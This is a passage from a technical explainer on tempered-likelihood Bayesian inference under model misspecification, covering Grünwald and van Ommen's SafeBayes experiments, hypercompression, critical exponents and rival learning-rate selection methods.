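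The exponent would have had to shrink in proportion to 1/n to keep the intervals wide enough to include the true threshold. Nachman and Thaler, who write that "all models are correct, as long as your dataset is small enough", propose an exponent that does this. They divide the log likelihood ratio by a measure of how badly the best-fitting version of the model fits the data. The measure stays near one for a correct model but grows in proportion to n for a wrong one, whose effective sample size therefore levels off.

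Their intervals still centre on the KL-best value and stay wide only if the misfit is visible in the data. A scale that adds half a gram to every reading causes no misfit, because a weight half a gram too high fits the readings perfectly. The interval would then narrow around the wrong weight, as it does under standard Bayes.

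## Grünwald's argument for a smaller exponent

Grünwald's main argument for a smaller exponent is that standard Bayes can give nearly all the posterior probability to hypotheses far from the KL-best one, even when the KL-best hypothesis is good and has plenty of prior probability near it. This is worse than a posterior of the wrong width, because correcting the width is enough only if the posterior is in roughly the right place. Grünwald and van Ommen produced this failure in ordinary linear regression.

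### The regression experiment

The task is to predict a number Y from 50 variables, each drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. Y is 0.1 times the sum of the first four variables, plus noise, and the other 46 are irrelevant. The analyst does not know how many variables matter, so she averages over 51 regression models, using the first 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 50 variables. All of them assume Gaussian noise with the same variance at every point.

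The priors are conventional. The model with p variables has a prior probability proportional to 1/[(p + 2) × (ln(p + 2))²], which falls slowly as p grows. Given the noise variance σ², each coefficient has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance σ². The noise variance has an inverse gamma prior with parameters 1 and 1/40, which carries about as much information as two earlier observations with noise variance 1/40.

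Grünwald and van Ommen generated data in two ways. In the control, the model is correct and the noise variance is 1/40 everywhere. In the other version, they toss a fair coin before each observation. If it lands heads, all the predictors and Y are exactly zero. If it lands tails, they generate the observation as in the control but with a noise variance of 1/20, so the average noise variance is still 1/40. They call the points at zero "easy" because the true regression equation passes exactly through them. One would expect such points to help, or at least do no harm.

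The model is wrong only in assuming constant noise. It contains the true regression equation, and the KL-best hypothesis is that equation with a noise variance of 1/40. As in any linear regression, this hypothesis also has the smallest mean squared error, and its noise variance equals that error, so finding it would be a complete success by most standards.

The researchers repeated each version 30 times and averaged the results. They tracked the squared error on new data, the number of variables in the most probable model, and the ratio of the actual squared error to the error expected under the posterior. A ratio above one means overconfidence. They also ran SafeBayes, Grünwald's algorithm for choosing the exponent from the data.

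| | Standard Bayes, correct model | Standard Bayes, wrong model | SafeBayes, wrong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Quickly approaches the minimum | Far above the minimum at first, with a slow recovery | Approaches the minimum with about twice as many observations as in the control |
| Most probable model | Settles on four variables | Has far too many variables | Soon settles on four variables |
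| Confidence | Accurate | Much too high | Much closer to accurate |

Grünwald and van Ommen, in *Supplementary material of "Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models"*, report that the squared error of standard Bayes is about three times the minimum until roughly 100 observations. SafeBayes needs twice as many observations in the wrong-model version as in the control, as one should expect, because half of the observations in that version are identical and provide little information about the coefficients. When they raised the number of candidate variables from 50 to 100, standard Bayes took much longer to recover in the wrong-model version, while the results for the control and SafeBayes hardly changed.

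The problem is easier to picture with a single input, distributed uniformly between −1 and 1. The true curve is flat at zero, and the analyst fits polynomials of up to degree 50. Half the points again lie exactly at (0, 0). With 100 points, standard Bayes produces a curve that swings well away from zero, while SafeBayes picks an exponent of about 0.4 and stays close to the flat line. Standard Bayes also does well if the analyst deletes the 50 points at (0, 0), so including them makes its fit worse even though they lie exactly on the true curve.

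### How much depends on the details

Grünwald and van Ommen call their data source "evilly chosen". Real data rarely include hundreds of identical, noiseless points, so they also varied the set-up. The same problems appear on a smaller scale when the easy points scatter a little around zero. They also appear with uniform instead of normal variables, with a uniform prior on the number of variables, and with a single model that includes all 50 variables.

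They found two exceptions in which standard Bayes worked well. In the first, half the points were easy and the prior was one that Adrian Raftery and colleagues had recommended in 1997, but with the same prior standard Bayes failed badly when the share of easy points was somewhat higher. In the second, the analyst fixed the noise variance well above 1/40 instead of estimating it.

The Akaike and Bayesian information criteria and cross-validation, three popular non-Bayesian ways of choosing a model, also had severe problems with these data, so the difficulty is not limited to Bayes' rule. Grünwald and van Ommen cite a preliminary study by Rianne de Heide as evidence that the problem matters in practice. The study used daily maximum temperatures at Seattle airport and air pollution measurements from London, two data sets in which the noise also seems to vary. Standard Bayes overfitted both,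 and SafeBayes did substantially better. These results show that the failure can happen outside a simulation, but not how often it does.

### A guarantee that seems to rule the failure out

The failure is surprising because standard Bayes has a strong guarantee even when the model is wrong. A Bayesian forecasts each observation with a mixture, the average of the hypotheses' forecasts weighted by their current probabilities. Multiplied together, these forecasts give the probability of the whole data set as the sum of prior × likelihood over all hypotheses. A sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them, so for every hypothesis θ,

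total loss of the mixture ≤ total loss of θ + ln [1 ÷ prior(θ)]

Here loss means logarithmic loss. If two hypotheses about a coin have equal prior probability, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of the better hypothesis by at most ln 2, or about 0.69, for any number of tosses and any true process.

In regression the coefficients vary continuously, so no single hypothesis has a positive prior probability. In 1998 Andrew Barron published a version that covers this case. It bounds the expected total loss, with an extra term that depends on how much prior probability lies near the KL-best hypothesis. In the experiment this term is about 3 ln n after n observations, apart from a constant, because each of the six quantities in the KL-best hypothesis (an intercept, four coefficients and the noise variance) contributes half of ln n. After 100 observations the term is about 14, or 0.14 per observation,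 and the amount per observation keeps shrinking.

So the Bayesian forecasts have to be nearly as good as those of the KL-best hypothesis, or better. For any single regression hypothesis, logarithmic loss and squared error are closely linked:

average logarithmic loss = average squared error ÷ (2σ²) + ½ ln(2πσ²)

If a hypothesis in the model has a logarithmic loss close to the minimum, its squared error must also be close to the minimum. This guarantee does not extend to the Bayesian forecast, which is a mixture of the hypotheses and need not resemble any of them, so the forecast's squared error can be three times too large.

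### Benign and bad misspecification

Grünwald and van Ommen call misspecification bad if some mixture of the hypotheses is closer to the truth in KL divergence than any single hypothesis is, and benign otherwise. It can be bad only if the set of hypotheses is not closed under mixing, meaning that averaging two of its members can produce a distribution outside the set.

The coin that lands heads with probability 2/3 is a small example. A mixture of the model's two hypotheses, 3/4 and 1/4, can forecast exactly 2/3, so the misspecification is bad, although with only two hypotheses it does little lasting damage. If the model contained every probability from 1/4 to 3/4, it would be closed under mixing, and in this case it would also contain the truth.

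A regression model with normal noise is not closed under mixing, even though the average of two regression lines is another regression line. The model's forecasts are probability distributions, and an equal mixture of two narrow normal distributions with distant means has two peaks, so it is not normal. Grünwald and van Ommen point out in the 2014 version that, to close the model, the analyst would have to let the noise at each point follow any mixture of any number of normal distributions, which is impractical.

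In the experiment, a mixture can give precise forecasts at the easy points and less precise ones elsewhere, which no single hypothesis can do. The KL-best hypothesis has a noise variance of 1/40 everywhere, although the easy points have no noise and the others have a variance of 1/20. A mixture can do better by combining many hypotheses that have a small noise variance and many nonzero coefficients. At the easy points all the variables are zero, so the coefficients have no effect and these hypotheses all give a precise forecast close to zero. Away from zero their forecasts differ, which makes the mixture much less precise there.

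If the mixture's variance at the easy points is a tenth of 1/40, its loss at each one is ½ ln 10, or about 1.15, lower than the KL-best hypothesis's. It can lose up to that much on each of the other points and still have the lower total loss. Grünwald and van Ommen found this pattern in the polynomial version after 50 observations. The forecast had a very small variance at zero and the wrong mean elsewhere, but the gain at zero exceeded the loss elsewhere. The most probable polynomial then had a degree of about 50, while the best one was a constant.

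The easy points also explain why such complicated hypotheses gain probability. Every easy point favours a small noise variance. The noisy points would normally count against one, but with 50 coefficients and only about 25 noisy points, a hypothesis can pass close to all of them. It can then have a small variance, and its probability rises with each easy point. These hypotheses predict badly on new data.

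### Hypercompression

Grünwald and van Ommen call it hypercompression when the Bayesian mixture has a smaller total logarithmic loss on the data than the KL-best hypothesis. The name comes from data compression, where logarithmic loss measures the length of a coded message. Barron's bound still holds under hypercompression, but because the mixture predicts very well, not because the posterior is close to the KL-best hypothesis. When the observations are independent and the prior puts enough probability near the KL-best hypothesis, the posterior can stay away from that hypothesis only if the mixture predicts about as well as it does or better.

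Hypercompression would be very unlikely if the model were correct. If θ is true, the ratio of the mixture's probability for the data to the probability under θ has an average of one, because averaging it over the data sets that θ could produce gives the sum of the mixture's probabilities. A positive quantity with an average of one has a probability of at most e^(−K) of reaching e^K. The probability that the mixture's loss is at least K units lower than θ's is therefore at most e^(−K).

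In one run of the experiment, the mixture was ahead of the KL-best hypothesis by about 30 units after roughly 90 observations. Under a correct model, the probability of a lead this large is below e^(−30), or about one in ten trillion. A forecaster who predicted with one hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior would have done terribly until around 100 observations, then abruptly started doing almost as well as the mixture.

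In a milder form, spurious compression, the mixture only matches the KL-best hypothesis but still consists of bad ones. This can occur even when the model is correct, as in Zhang's example with 2^n rivals, each restricted to half of the possible values. Any exponent below one prevents it in that case, but under bad misspecification the exponent may have to be much smaller.

None of this is a problem for someone who only wants forecasts with low logarithmic loss. Grünwald and van Ommen say that standard Bayes is fine for that purpose, and hypercompression means that it does better than any single hypothesis could. The argument for a smaller exponent applies to someone who wants to know which variables matter, how large the coefficients are, or how far off the predictions will be. If the aim is to understand what produces the data, they regard a small exponent mainly as a warning that the model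 needs revising. In this experiment, the obvious revision would be to let the noise vary.

### Deriving the critical exponent

To see why a smaller exponent helps, Grünwald and van Ommen rewrite the generalized posterior as a standard posterior under a different model. They replace each hypothesis θ with a reweighted distribution:

reweighted probability of x under θ = p*(x) × [p(x | θ) ÷ p(x | KL-best)]^η

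Here p*(x) is the true probability of x. When standard Bayes is applied to the reweighted distributions with the original prior, the factors p*(x) and p(x | KL-best) cancel because they are the same for every hypothesis. This leaves prior × likelihood^η, the generalized Bayes rule. The analyst can compute this posterior without knowing p*, which appears only in the argument.

For the KL-best hypothesis, the ratio in brackets is one, so its reweighted distribution is the true distribution p*. The new model is therefore correctly specified, and results about standard Bayes with correct models apply to it.

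They apply only if the reweighted probabilities sum to at most one under every hypothesis. If a sum is below one, assigning the missing probability to an extra outcome that never occurs gives a proper distribution. The critical exponent is the largest exponent for which every sum is at most one.

At an exponent of one, the sum for θ is the average of p(x | θ) ÷ p(x | KL-best) over the true process. Mixing a tiny share of θ into the KL-best hypothesis lowers the logarithmic loss if and only if this average is above one. So an exponent of one meets the condition exactly when the misspecification is benign, and when it is bad, the critical exponent is below one.

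At or below the critical exponent, the KL-best reweighted distribution is the true one, so its divergence is zero and no mixture of the reweighted distributions can beat it. This rules out hypercompression in the reweighted model. Barron's bound then works as first expected, because the Bayesian forecasts can only be good if they are close to those of the KL-best hypothesis.

A smaller exponent slows learning. The reweighted log odds are η times the original ones, so the guarantee for the original hypotheses is weaker by a factor of 1/η. At an exponent of 0.5, it takes about twice as many observations to reach the same guarantee. A needlessly small exponent therefore wastes data, and the best choice is usually the critical exponent or a value slightly below it.

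### The critical exponent for the coin

For the coin, 3/4 is the KL-best hypothesis, so only 1/4 needs checking. After heads, the likelihood ratio of 1/4 to 3/4 is 1/3, and after tails it is 3. Heads have a true probability of 2/3, so the condition is

2/3 × (1/3)^η + 1/3 × 3^η ≤ 1

Writing u for 3^η turns this into u² − 3u + 2 ≤ 0, or (u − 1)(u − 2) ≤ 0, which holds when u is between 1 and 2. The critical exponent is therefore the one at which 3^η equals 2:

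η = ln 2 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 0.63

At this exponent, the 1/4 hypothesis becomes a coin that lands heads with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, and the 3/4 hypothesis becomes the true coin. Each toss now changes the odds by a factor of 2 instead of 3, and 2 is the correct likelihood ratio for distinguishing a coin with a 2/3 chance of heads from one with a 1/3 chance.

Strongly misleading evidence is more likely when the true probability of heads is 2/3 than when it is 3/4. Starting from even odds, standard Bayes reaches 81 to 1 in favour of the worse hypothesis if tails ever lead heads by four tosses. With a true probability of 2/3, the chance that tails ever lead by k tosses is (1/2)^k, which is 1/16 for a lead of four. With a true probability of 3/4, the chance of that lead would be (1/3)^4, or 1/81.

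| Largest lead of tails over heads | Standard odds for 1/4 | Odds at the critical exponent | Chance of ever reaching this lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 81 to 1 | 16 to 1 | 1/16 |
| 10 | 59,049 to 1 | 1,024 to 1 | 1/1,024 |

If the model is correct, someone who starts from even odds has a probability of at most 1/K of ever seeing odds of K to 1 against the true hypothesis. Standard Bayes breaks this limit in this example, where odds of 81 to 1 for the worse hypothesis occur about five times as often as the limit allows. The critical exponent restores the limit, with the KL-best hypothesis in place of the true one, but it slows learning. Reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 for the better hypothesis takes about 30 tosses on average, compared with 21 under standard Bayes.

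With two hypotheses, a misleading run of tails causes only a temporary problem. The problem becomes serious with many rivals, because each could fit the data better by chance. Suppose there are 59,049 rivals, each with a prior 59,049 times smaller than that of the KL-best hypothesis. Each performs against the KL-best hypothesis as 1/4 does against 3/4, but different observations favor different rivals. Under standard Bayes, a rival matches the KL-best hypothesis's posterior probability when the observations favoring it outnumber those against it by ten. Each rival has a 1/1,024 probability of ever reaching that lead, so about 58 do so on average. If the KL-best hypothesis were true, the average would be at most one. At the critical exponent, a rival needs a lead of 16, and the average number that reach it is 0.9.

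If the analyst fixes the noise variance at 1/40 in the regression experiment, the same condition gives a critical exponent of 1/2, not far from the 0.4 that SafeBayes picked in the polynomial version. Only the noisy points carry information about the coefficients of the variables, and their noise variance is 1/20, twice what she assumes. The exponent of 1/2 is the correction for misjudged noise, σ² ÷ s², applied to the noisy points. If she fixed the variance at 1/20, the critical exponent would be one, which fits the finding that standard Bayes works well with a large fixed variance.

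The condition is harder to satisfy when the analyst has to estimate the variance. A hypothesis with a tiny noise variance gives the points at exactly zero a very high probability density, so its sum exceeds one at any positive exponent. Grünwald and van Ommen note that their account still works, with some modifications, when the critical exponent is zero. But the condition then no longer directly determines the exponent, so the analyst needs another way to choose it.

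### A proof in classification

In the regression experiment, standard Bayes recovered once the samples were very large. It needed more data to recover with 100 candidate variables than with 50, which suggests that with infinitely many it might never recover. Grünwald and van Ommen do not prove this, showing only that a known theorem that would otherwise guarantee recovery does not apply to the infinite case.

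*Suboptimal behavior of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* (Grünwald and Langford, 2007) contains a proof for a different problem, in which an analyst wants to predict a binary label from an infinite list of binary features. Each classifier uses the value of one feature as its prediction. One classifier is good, and all the others are worse.

In one case that satisfies the conditions of the proof, 40 percent of the examples are hard and 60 percent are easy. On the hard examples, every classifier guesses at random, independently of the others. On the easy ones, the good classifier is always right, and the rivals are too, except on one in twelve, where they all make the same mistake. The good classifier therefore has an error rate of 20 percent, and each rival 25 percent.

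Bayes' rule needs probabilities, so the analyst assumes that each classifier's error rate is the same for every example. Machine learning researchers often make this assumption, which corresponds to constant noise in regression. It is wrong here because the errors fall mostly on the hard examples.

After 1,000 examples, about 400 of them hard, the probability that a given rival has guessed all the hard ones correctly is 2^(−400). But the list of rivals is endless, and at least one of the first 2^400 or so has probably done it. The proof uses a prior that falls slowly along the list, roughly as 1/k for the kth classifier, so that rival's prior is about 2^(−400).

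The lucky rival makes about 50 errors on the 1,000 examples, compared with 200 for the good classifier. A particular sequence with 50 errors has a probability of about 2^(−286) when the error rate is 5 percent, and one with 200 errors has a probability of about 2^(−722) when the rate is 20 percent. Apart from smaller terms, the lucky rival's prior times its likelihood is 2^(−686), which is about 2^36 times the value for the good classifier. With 2,000 examples the factor is about 2^72. The leading rival may be a different one by then, but it will also be wrong on 25 percent of new examples.

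A full Bayesian analysis averages over all the classifiers instead of using only one, but this does not help enough. On the easy examples where the rivals are all wrong, their combined weight exceeds that of the good classifier, so the Bayesian prediction is wrong too. Grünwald and Langford prove that, with probability approaching one, the Bayesian prediction has an error rate of at least 25 percent for all sufficiently large samples. When the best classifier has an error rate of 20 percent, their construction can raise the Bayesian rate to almost 25.9 percent. For an analyst who uses only the most probable classifier, the rate can be almost 36 percent.

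The bound on total logarithmic loss also limits how many mistakes standard Bayes can make. Whenever the Bayesian prediction is wrong, it gave the true label a probability of at most 1/2, so its logarithmic loss is at least one bit. If the best classifier is wrong 1 percent of the time, standard Bayes is wrong at most about 8 percent of the time on average in the long run.

Grünwald and Langford show that the data and the prior contain enough information to find the good classifier, because another method finds it using both. That method picks the classifier with the smallest sum of observed error rate and a penalty, √[(ln(1/prior) + ln m) ÷ (2m)], where m is the number of examples. Because of the penalty, a classifier far down the list needs a much lower observed error rate to be picked, so it is less likely to be picked by luck.

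A smaller exponent has a similar effect, since it discounts the lucky record but leaves the prior at full weight. With an exponent of 1/2, the good classifier's powered likelihood is about 2^(−361) after 1,000 examples. This must still be multiplied by its prior, which does not shrink as the data accumulate. For the rival that guessed every hard example correctly, the prior times the powered likelihood is 2^(−400) × 2^(−143), or 2^(−543), so the good classifier now receives far more posterior weight.

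Grünwald and van Ommen concede that this classification problem is much more artificial than their regression problem. The proof also depends on the slowly falling prior. If the prior falls as a higher power of 1/k, the possible damage is much smaller, and the argument works only when the best classifier has a low enough error rate. With a finite list of N classifiers, the analysis implies that standard Bayes does worse than the penalized method while the number of examples is below log₂ N, which is about 20 for a million classifiers. Standard Bayes can also do worse for longer. In the example above, a list of a million classifiers probably contains a rival that gets every hard example right until there are about 50 examples in all.

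## How the exponent is chosen: SafeBayes and its rivals

The critical exponent depends on the true process, which the analyst does not know, so she must choose an exponent another way. With SafeBayes, she compares how well different exponents would have predicted the data, one observation at a time. Rival methods aim for intervals of the right width or a fixed tolerance for error, and they can give very different exponents on the same data.

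### SafeBayes step by step

Grünwald and van Ommen give the algorithm in a form that amounts to these steps:

1. List candidate exponents, starting at 1 and falling by a constant factor. In their experiments each candidate is about 0.79 times the one before, and the list ends at 1/256, which makes 25 candidates.
2. For one candidate η, compute the generalized posterior from all the observations before the ith. For the first observation, this is the prior.
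3. Find every hypothesis's logarithmic loss on the ith observation, and average these losses using the posterior probabilities as weights. The result is the expected loss of a forecaster who draws one hypothesis at random from the posterior and predicts with it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every observation and add up the results.
5. Do the same for the other candidates and choose the one with the smallest total. If there is a tie, choose the largest.

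The quantity to minimize is therefore

total(η) = sum over i of [sum over θ of posterior(θ | first i − 1 observations, η) × −ln p(xᵢ | θ)]

Grünwald showed in *The Safe Bayesian* that such a sparse list of candidates is enough.

Take the coin with hypotheses of 3/4 and 1/4, equally probable at the start. Suppose that heads and tails alternate for eight tosses, starting with heads, and that four more heads follow. Before the first toss, a randomly drawn hypothesis is equally likely to be either one, so its expected loss on heads is the average of 0.288 and 1.386, or 0.837. After that head, the hypothesis of 3/4 has a probability of 0.75 under standard Bayes and 0.634 at an exponent of 0.5. The next toss lands tails, which costs 1.112 under standard Bayes but only 0.984 at 0.5. Over all twelve tosses the totals are:

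| Exponent | Total loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.92 |
| 0.5 | 9.84 |
| 0.25 | 9.91 |

With these three candidates, SafeBayes picks 0.5. The order of the tosses affects this choice, although it does not affect the final posterior at any given exponent. If all eight heads had come before the four tails, SafeBayes would have picked 1.

### Why the usual loss does not work

A more familiar approach would be to score each exponent by the loss of the whole mixture. The exponent with the smallest total loss is then also the one that makes the data most probable. A Bayesian with a uniform prior on η would choose the same value. (Simply adding η to the formula as one more unknown fails for discrete data, because p^η is largest when η is zero.)

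Grünwald and van Ommen write that their first instinct was to choose the exponent that minimizes the loss of the mixture of hypotheses, but that this tends to pick values close to one and does not improve predictions when the model is wrong. The reason is hypercompression, in which bad hypotheses combine into a good forecast. The mixture's loss is then small at exactly the exponents the analyst should avoid.

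The coin with a true probability of 2/3 shows how differently the two losses rank beliefs:

| Belief | Average loss of the mixture | Average loss of a randomly drawn hypothesis | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of 3/4 | 0.654 | 0.654 | 0 |
| 5/6 on 3/4 and 1/6 on 1/4 | 0.637 | 0.715 | 0.078 |

The divided belief has the lower mixture loss because its forecast is the true 2/3, but certainty about the KL-best hypothesis gives a lower loss for a random draw. No hypothesis has a lower average loss than the KL-best one, so a random draw can have a low average loss only if most of the posterior lies on hypotheses that are nearly as good.

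Grünwald and van Ommen tested the Bayesian choice of η in a version of their regression experiment with a single model containing all 50 variables. In that model, 1/η has the same effect on the estimated coefficients as the penalty in ridge regression, a standard method that shrinks coefficients towards zero. Setting this penalty to the value that makes the data most probable, as Bayesians often do, gave the best results of any method when the model was correct, but terrible results when half the points were "easy". Putting a prior on η made essentially no difference. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (2013) also warns that this approach can "fail dramatically" when every model is wrong, although *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* has since revived the idea.

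Choosing the exponent by the mixture's loss can also make it much too small. Ray and colleagues simulated a regression in which the analyst omits a relevant variable and fixes the noise variance at 1, although the true variance without that variable is 2. They chose the exponent by how well the mixture predicted each observation from all the others. The chosen exponents fell roughly in proportion to 1/n as the sample size n grew. A small exponent widens the posterior, which spreads out the forecasts and makes up for the understated noise, but with exponents this small the posterior stops narrowing as data accumulate. The exponents SafeBayes chose seemed to settle at a constant.

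### The mixability gap

The difference in the last column of the table is the mixability gap:

mixability gap = expected loss of a randomly drawn hypothesis − loss of the mixture

The gap is never negative, and it is zero when all hypotheses with positive posterior probability make the same forecast. It therefore measures how far the posterior is from concentrating on one forecast. For the coin with hypotheses of 3/4 and 1/4, a posterior split evenly between them has a gap of 0.837 − 0.693 = 0.144 on either outcome.

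In the 2014 version of their paper, Grünwald and van Ommen prove that someone who believes their model and prior should expect the total gap to grow more slowly than any power of n. A large total therefore suggests that the model is wrong. The proof assumes a countable set of hypotheses with bounded likelihood ratios, so it does not cover their regression problem.

Their example of a large total is a fair coin with two equally bad hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 0.2 or that it is 0.8. The posterior usually puts nearly all its weight on one of them, so anyone who looks at it only once will probably see no problem. But the numbers of heads and tails become equal on the order of √n times in n tosses. Each time, the posterior returns to even odds and the next toss adds 0.22 to the total gap. SafeBayes can detect this because it adds up losses over the whole sequence.

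For exponents below one, Grünwald and van Ommen define the gap relative to a modified mixture loss, −(1/η) × ln(average of p^η). The total that SafeBayes minimizes then splits into two parts:

total(η) = −(1/η) × ln [sum over θ of prior(θ) × likelihood(θ)^η] + total gap at η

The first part is at most the total loss of any hypothesis θ plus (1/η) × ln[1/prior(θ)]. If the KL-best hypothesis has a prior of 1/1,000, the extra term is 6.9 at an exponent of 1 and 27.6 at 0.25, so a smaller exponent raises this bound. But the gap per observation has an upper limit that shrinks towards zero as the exponent does. SafeBayes searches for the exponent that best balances the two.

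### The in-model variant and the computing cost

In a variant called in-model SafeBayes, the analyst averages the parameters over the posterior before computing the loss. In regression, the analyst predicts with the averaged coefficients and noise variance. These averages define a single hypothesis in the model, so this loss cannot benefit from hypercompression either.

Grünwald and van Ommen found that neither the in-model variant nor the original was clearly better. The in-model variant usually had the smaller squared error but overestimated its errors, while the original estimated the accuracy of its predictions better. If the noise variance is fixed, the in-model variant chooses the exponent that minimizes the total squared error of the successive predictions. Ordinary cross-validation with squared error also worked well for prediction, but cross-validation with the mixture's logarithmic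 loss did not.

SafeBayes can choose an exponent below one even when the model is correct, so a low exponent does not prove that the model is wrong. In the experiment with a single 50-variable model, SafeBayes predicted better than standard Bayes even when the model was correct, because the true coefficients were much smaller than expected under the prior. When Grünwald and van Ommen drew the coefficients from the prior, SafeBayes still usually chose 1/2 or 1/4, which reduced accuracy only slightly.

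SafeBayes takes a lot of computation. With 25 candidate exponents and 1,000 observations, it needs 25,000 posteriors. This is manageable when the posterior has a formula, but many models require a separate simulation for each posterior. Ray and colleagues repeated most of their simulation experiments 1,000 times, but ran SafeBayes only 100 times at the largest sample size of 5,000.

### Tests on lasso and logistic regression

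In *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression*, de Heide and colleagues tried other models and priors, including the Bayesian lasso, whose prior favours coefficients close to zero. Standard Bayes with this prior had given adequate results on Grünwald and van Ommen's original data, which might suggest that the prior makes a smaller exponent unnecessary.

They reused the problem in which the true curve is flat and about half the points lie at (0, 0), but fitted sines and cosines instead of polynomials. With 50 points and 101 possible terms, the standard Bayesian lasso fitted the noise, while an exponent of 0.25 gave excellent results. With 201 terms, the prediction error of standard Bayes at first grew as data were added. The same happened with the horseshoe, another popular prior for problems with few important variables. SafeBayes did much better than both.

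They also tested logistic regression, which predicts a binary outcome, with 25 irrelevant features. An exponent of 0.125 gave substantially lower logarithmic loss than standard Bayes. In this test they fixed the exponent in advance, so the result supports using a small exponent but does not show that SafeBayes would have found it.

On real data the differences were smaller. These are the mean squared errors on new observations:

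| Data | Horseshoe | Standard lasso | SafeBayes lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle daily maximum temperature (°C²) | 6.53 | 6.16 | 6.04 |
| London nitrogen dioxide (ppm²) | 1,169 | 1,201 | 1,142 |

Compared with the standard lasso, SafeBayes reduced the error by 2 percent in Seattle and 5 percent in London. It never chose an exponent of one for the Seattle data, whatever the prior or the split between training and test data. The improvement is therefore consistent, but much smaller than the threefold difference in Grünwald and van Ommen's simulation.

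### Rival methods

Holmes and Walker choose the exponent η based on how much a single observation should change a belief. As Wu and Martin explain, the method measures this change by squaring the difference between the slopes of the log posterior and the log prior, then averaging over the prior. Raising the likelihood to the power η multiplies this quantity by η². Holmes and Walker set η so that the average change on the real data equals the average change under standard Bayes if the KL-best hypothesis were true.

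The resulting exponent can be far from the one that gives intervals the right width. Suppose the analyst assumes a noise variance of 4 when it is really 16, so that the right exponent for intervals is 1/4. If her prior is centred on the true value and has variance v, Holmes and Walker's formula gives

η = √[(4 + v) ÷ (16 + v)]

This is 0.54 for a prior variance of 1 and 0.95 for a prior variance of 100. It never falls below 0.5.

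Lyddon, Holmes and Walker (2019) use a bootstrap that repeatedly gives the observations random weights and refits the model. The spread of the refitted estimates shows how precisely the data determine the parameters. They choose η so that the posterior's total Fisher information, a measure of precision, matches the value implied by this spread. With one parameter, the formula reduces to V/J, the exponent that corrects the posterior's width in large samples. With several parameters, η is a compromise between them.

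Syring and Martin (2019) try to choose the exponent so that 95 percent regions contain the true value 95 percent of the time. They draw new data sets of the same size from the observed data, with replacement, and compute a 95 percent region from each one at the current exponent. They count how many regions contain the estimate from the original data. They lower the exponent if fewer than 95 percent do and raise it if more do, taking smaller and smaller steps. Wu and Martin (2020) noted that the method worked well in practice but had no formal proof of coverage.

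Miller and Dunson's coarsened posterior needs a judgment from the analyst instead of an estimate. A standard Bayesian asks how probable each hypothesis is if it produced exactly these data. Miller and Dunson ask how probable it is if it produced data within some distance of these. They measure the distance by KL divergence and give the tolerated distance an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. The answer is approximately a power posterior with

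η = α ÷ (α + n)

In their test of whether a success rate is one half, α is 1,250, so the average tolerated divergence is 0.0008, about the divergence between success rates of 50 and 52 percent. The effective sample size cannot exceed α. Setting α this way suits an analyst who knows roughly how inaccurate her data or model are. If she does not know, the data do not determine α as they determine the exponent in the other methods.

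### How the methods compare on coverage

Wu and Martin compared SafeBayes with the first three of these rivals. In one experiment they estimated four regression coefficients while the noise depended on the first predictor. In the most severe case, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 when that predictor was in its lowest 5 percent, 1 when it was in its highest 5 percent, and 0.1 otherwise. For each sample size they simulated 1,000 data sets and checked how often a 95 percent region contained all four true coefficients. The average exponents are in brackets:

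| Observations | Syring and Martin | SafeBayes | Holmes and Walker | Lyddon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98% (0.54) | 87% (0.75) | 80% (0.94) | 38% (2.45) |
| 200 | 95% (0.53) | 86% (0.76) | 79% (0.91) | 53% (1.74) |
| 400 | 95% (0.53) | 84% (0.78) | 81% (0.89) | 69% (1.25) |

Lyddon and colleagues' method did worst but improved quickly with more data, which suggests that its formula is hard to estimate from small samples. In the mildest of the three cases, all four methods had coverage between 89 and 95 percent. In the middle case, Syring and Martin's method stayed at 94 or 95 percent, SafeBayes and Holmes and Walker's method had 88 to 90 percent, and Lyddon and colleagues' method had 76 to 88 percent. All four did well when the noise had heavy tails, though coverage for Lyddon and colleagues' method fell as low as 81 percent.

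The method designed for coverage unsurprisingly had the best coverage. With only four predictors, there was also little risk of the overfitting that SafeBayes is meant to prevent, and the coefficient estimates were equally accurate under every method.

SafeBayes can miss the critical exponent even in a simple problem. Suppose an analyst with a flat prior estimates an average from readings that are noisier than she assumes. The expected squared error of a hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior is the squared error of the posterior mean plus the posterior variance. The mean is the same at every exponent, and the variance is smallest at the largest exponent, so SafeBayes picks 1. That puts the posterior as close as possible to the best estimate but leaves the intervals too narrow. In Wu and Martin's simulation of such a problem, coverage fell steadily for SafeBayes and for Holmes and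 Walker's method as the error in the assumed noise grew, while it stayed at 95 percent for the other two methods.

The method with the most accurate estimates does not always have the right coverage. Wu and Martin estimated how much improvement patients need to feel that a treatment has worked, and they also tried SafeBayes with the loss that counts misclassified patients. It chose exponents of at least 0.95, and its coverage was only 59 to 83 percent. Syring and Martin's method chose exponents between 0.23 and 0.50 and had coverage of 93 to 97 percent. But in the most severe case with 400 patients, SafeBayes had the lower mean squared error, at 0.080 compared with 0.187 for Syring and Martin's method.

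Work in 2026 has mostly tried to get the right coverage with less computation. *Learning Rate Selection for Generalized Posteriors via Infinitesimal-Jackknife Variance Matching* (Tanaka, 2026) sets the exponent for one quantity of interest, which the analyst chooses first. She computes a posterior with a trial exponent, then uses it to find the quantity's posterior variance and to estimate the variance of its posterior mean across samples. She multiplies the trial exponent by the first variance divided by the second and computes the final posterior. With 100 readings, a flat prior, an assumed noise variance of 4 and a real one of 16, the two variances are 0.04 and about 0.16, so a trial exponent of 1 becomes about 1/4.

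This takes two posterior computations, whereas Syring and Martin's method typically took 1,000 to 10,000 in Tanaka's experiments. The intervals were about equally long and coverage was generally near 95 percent, although it was too low in small samples for quantile regression, which estimates a chosen percentile of the outcome. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026) can target the same exponent, but Tanaka points out that it requires the curvature of the loss, which is hard to estimate for losses with sharp corners. Both methods can give a different exponent for each quantity, so the analyst may need several posteriors from one data set.

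### Guarantees for exponents chosen from the data

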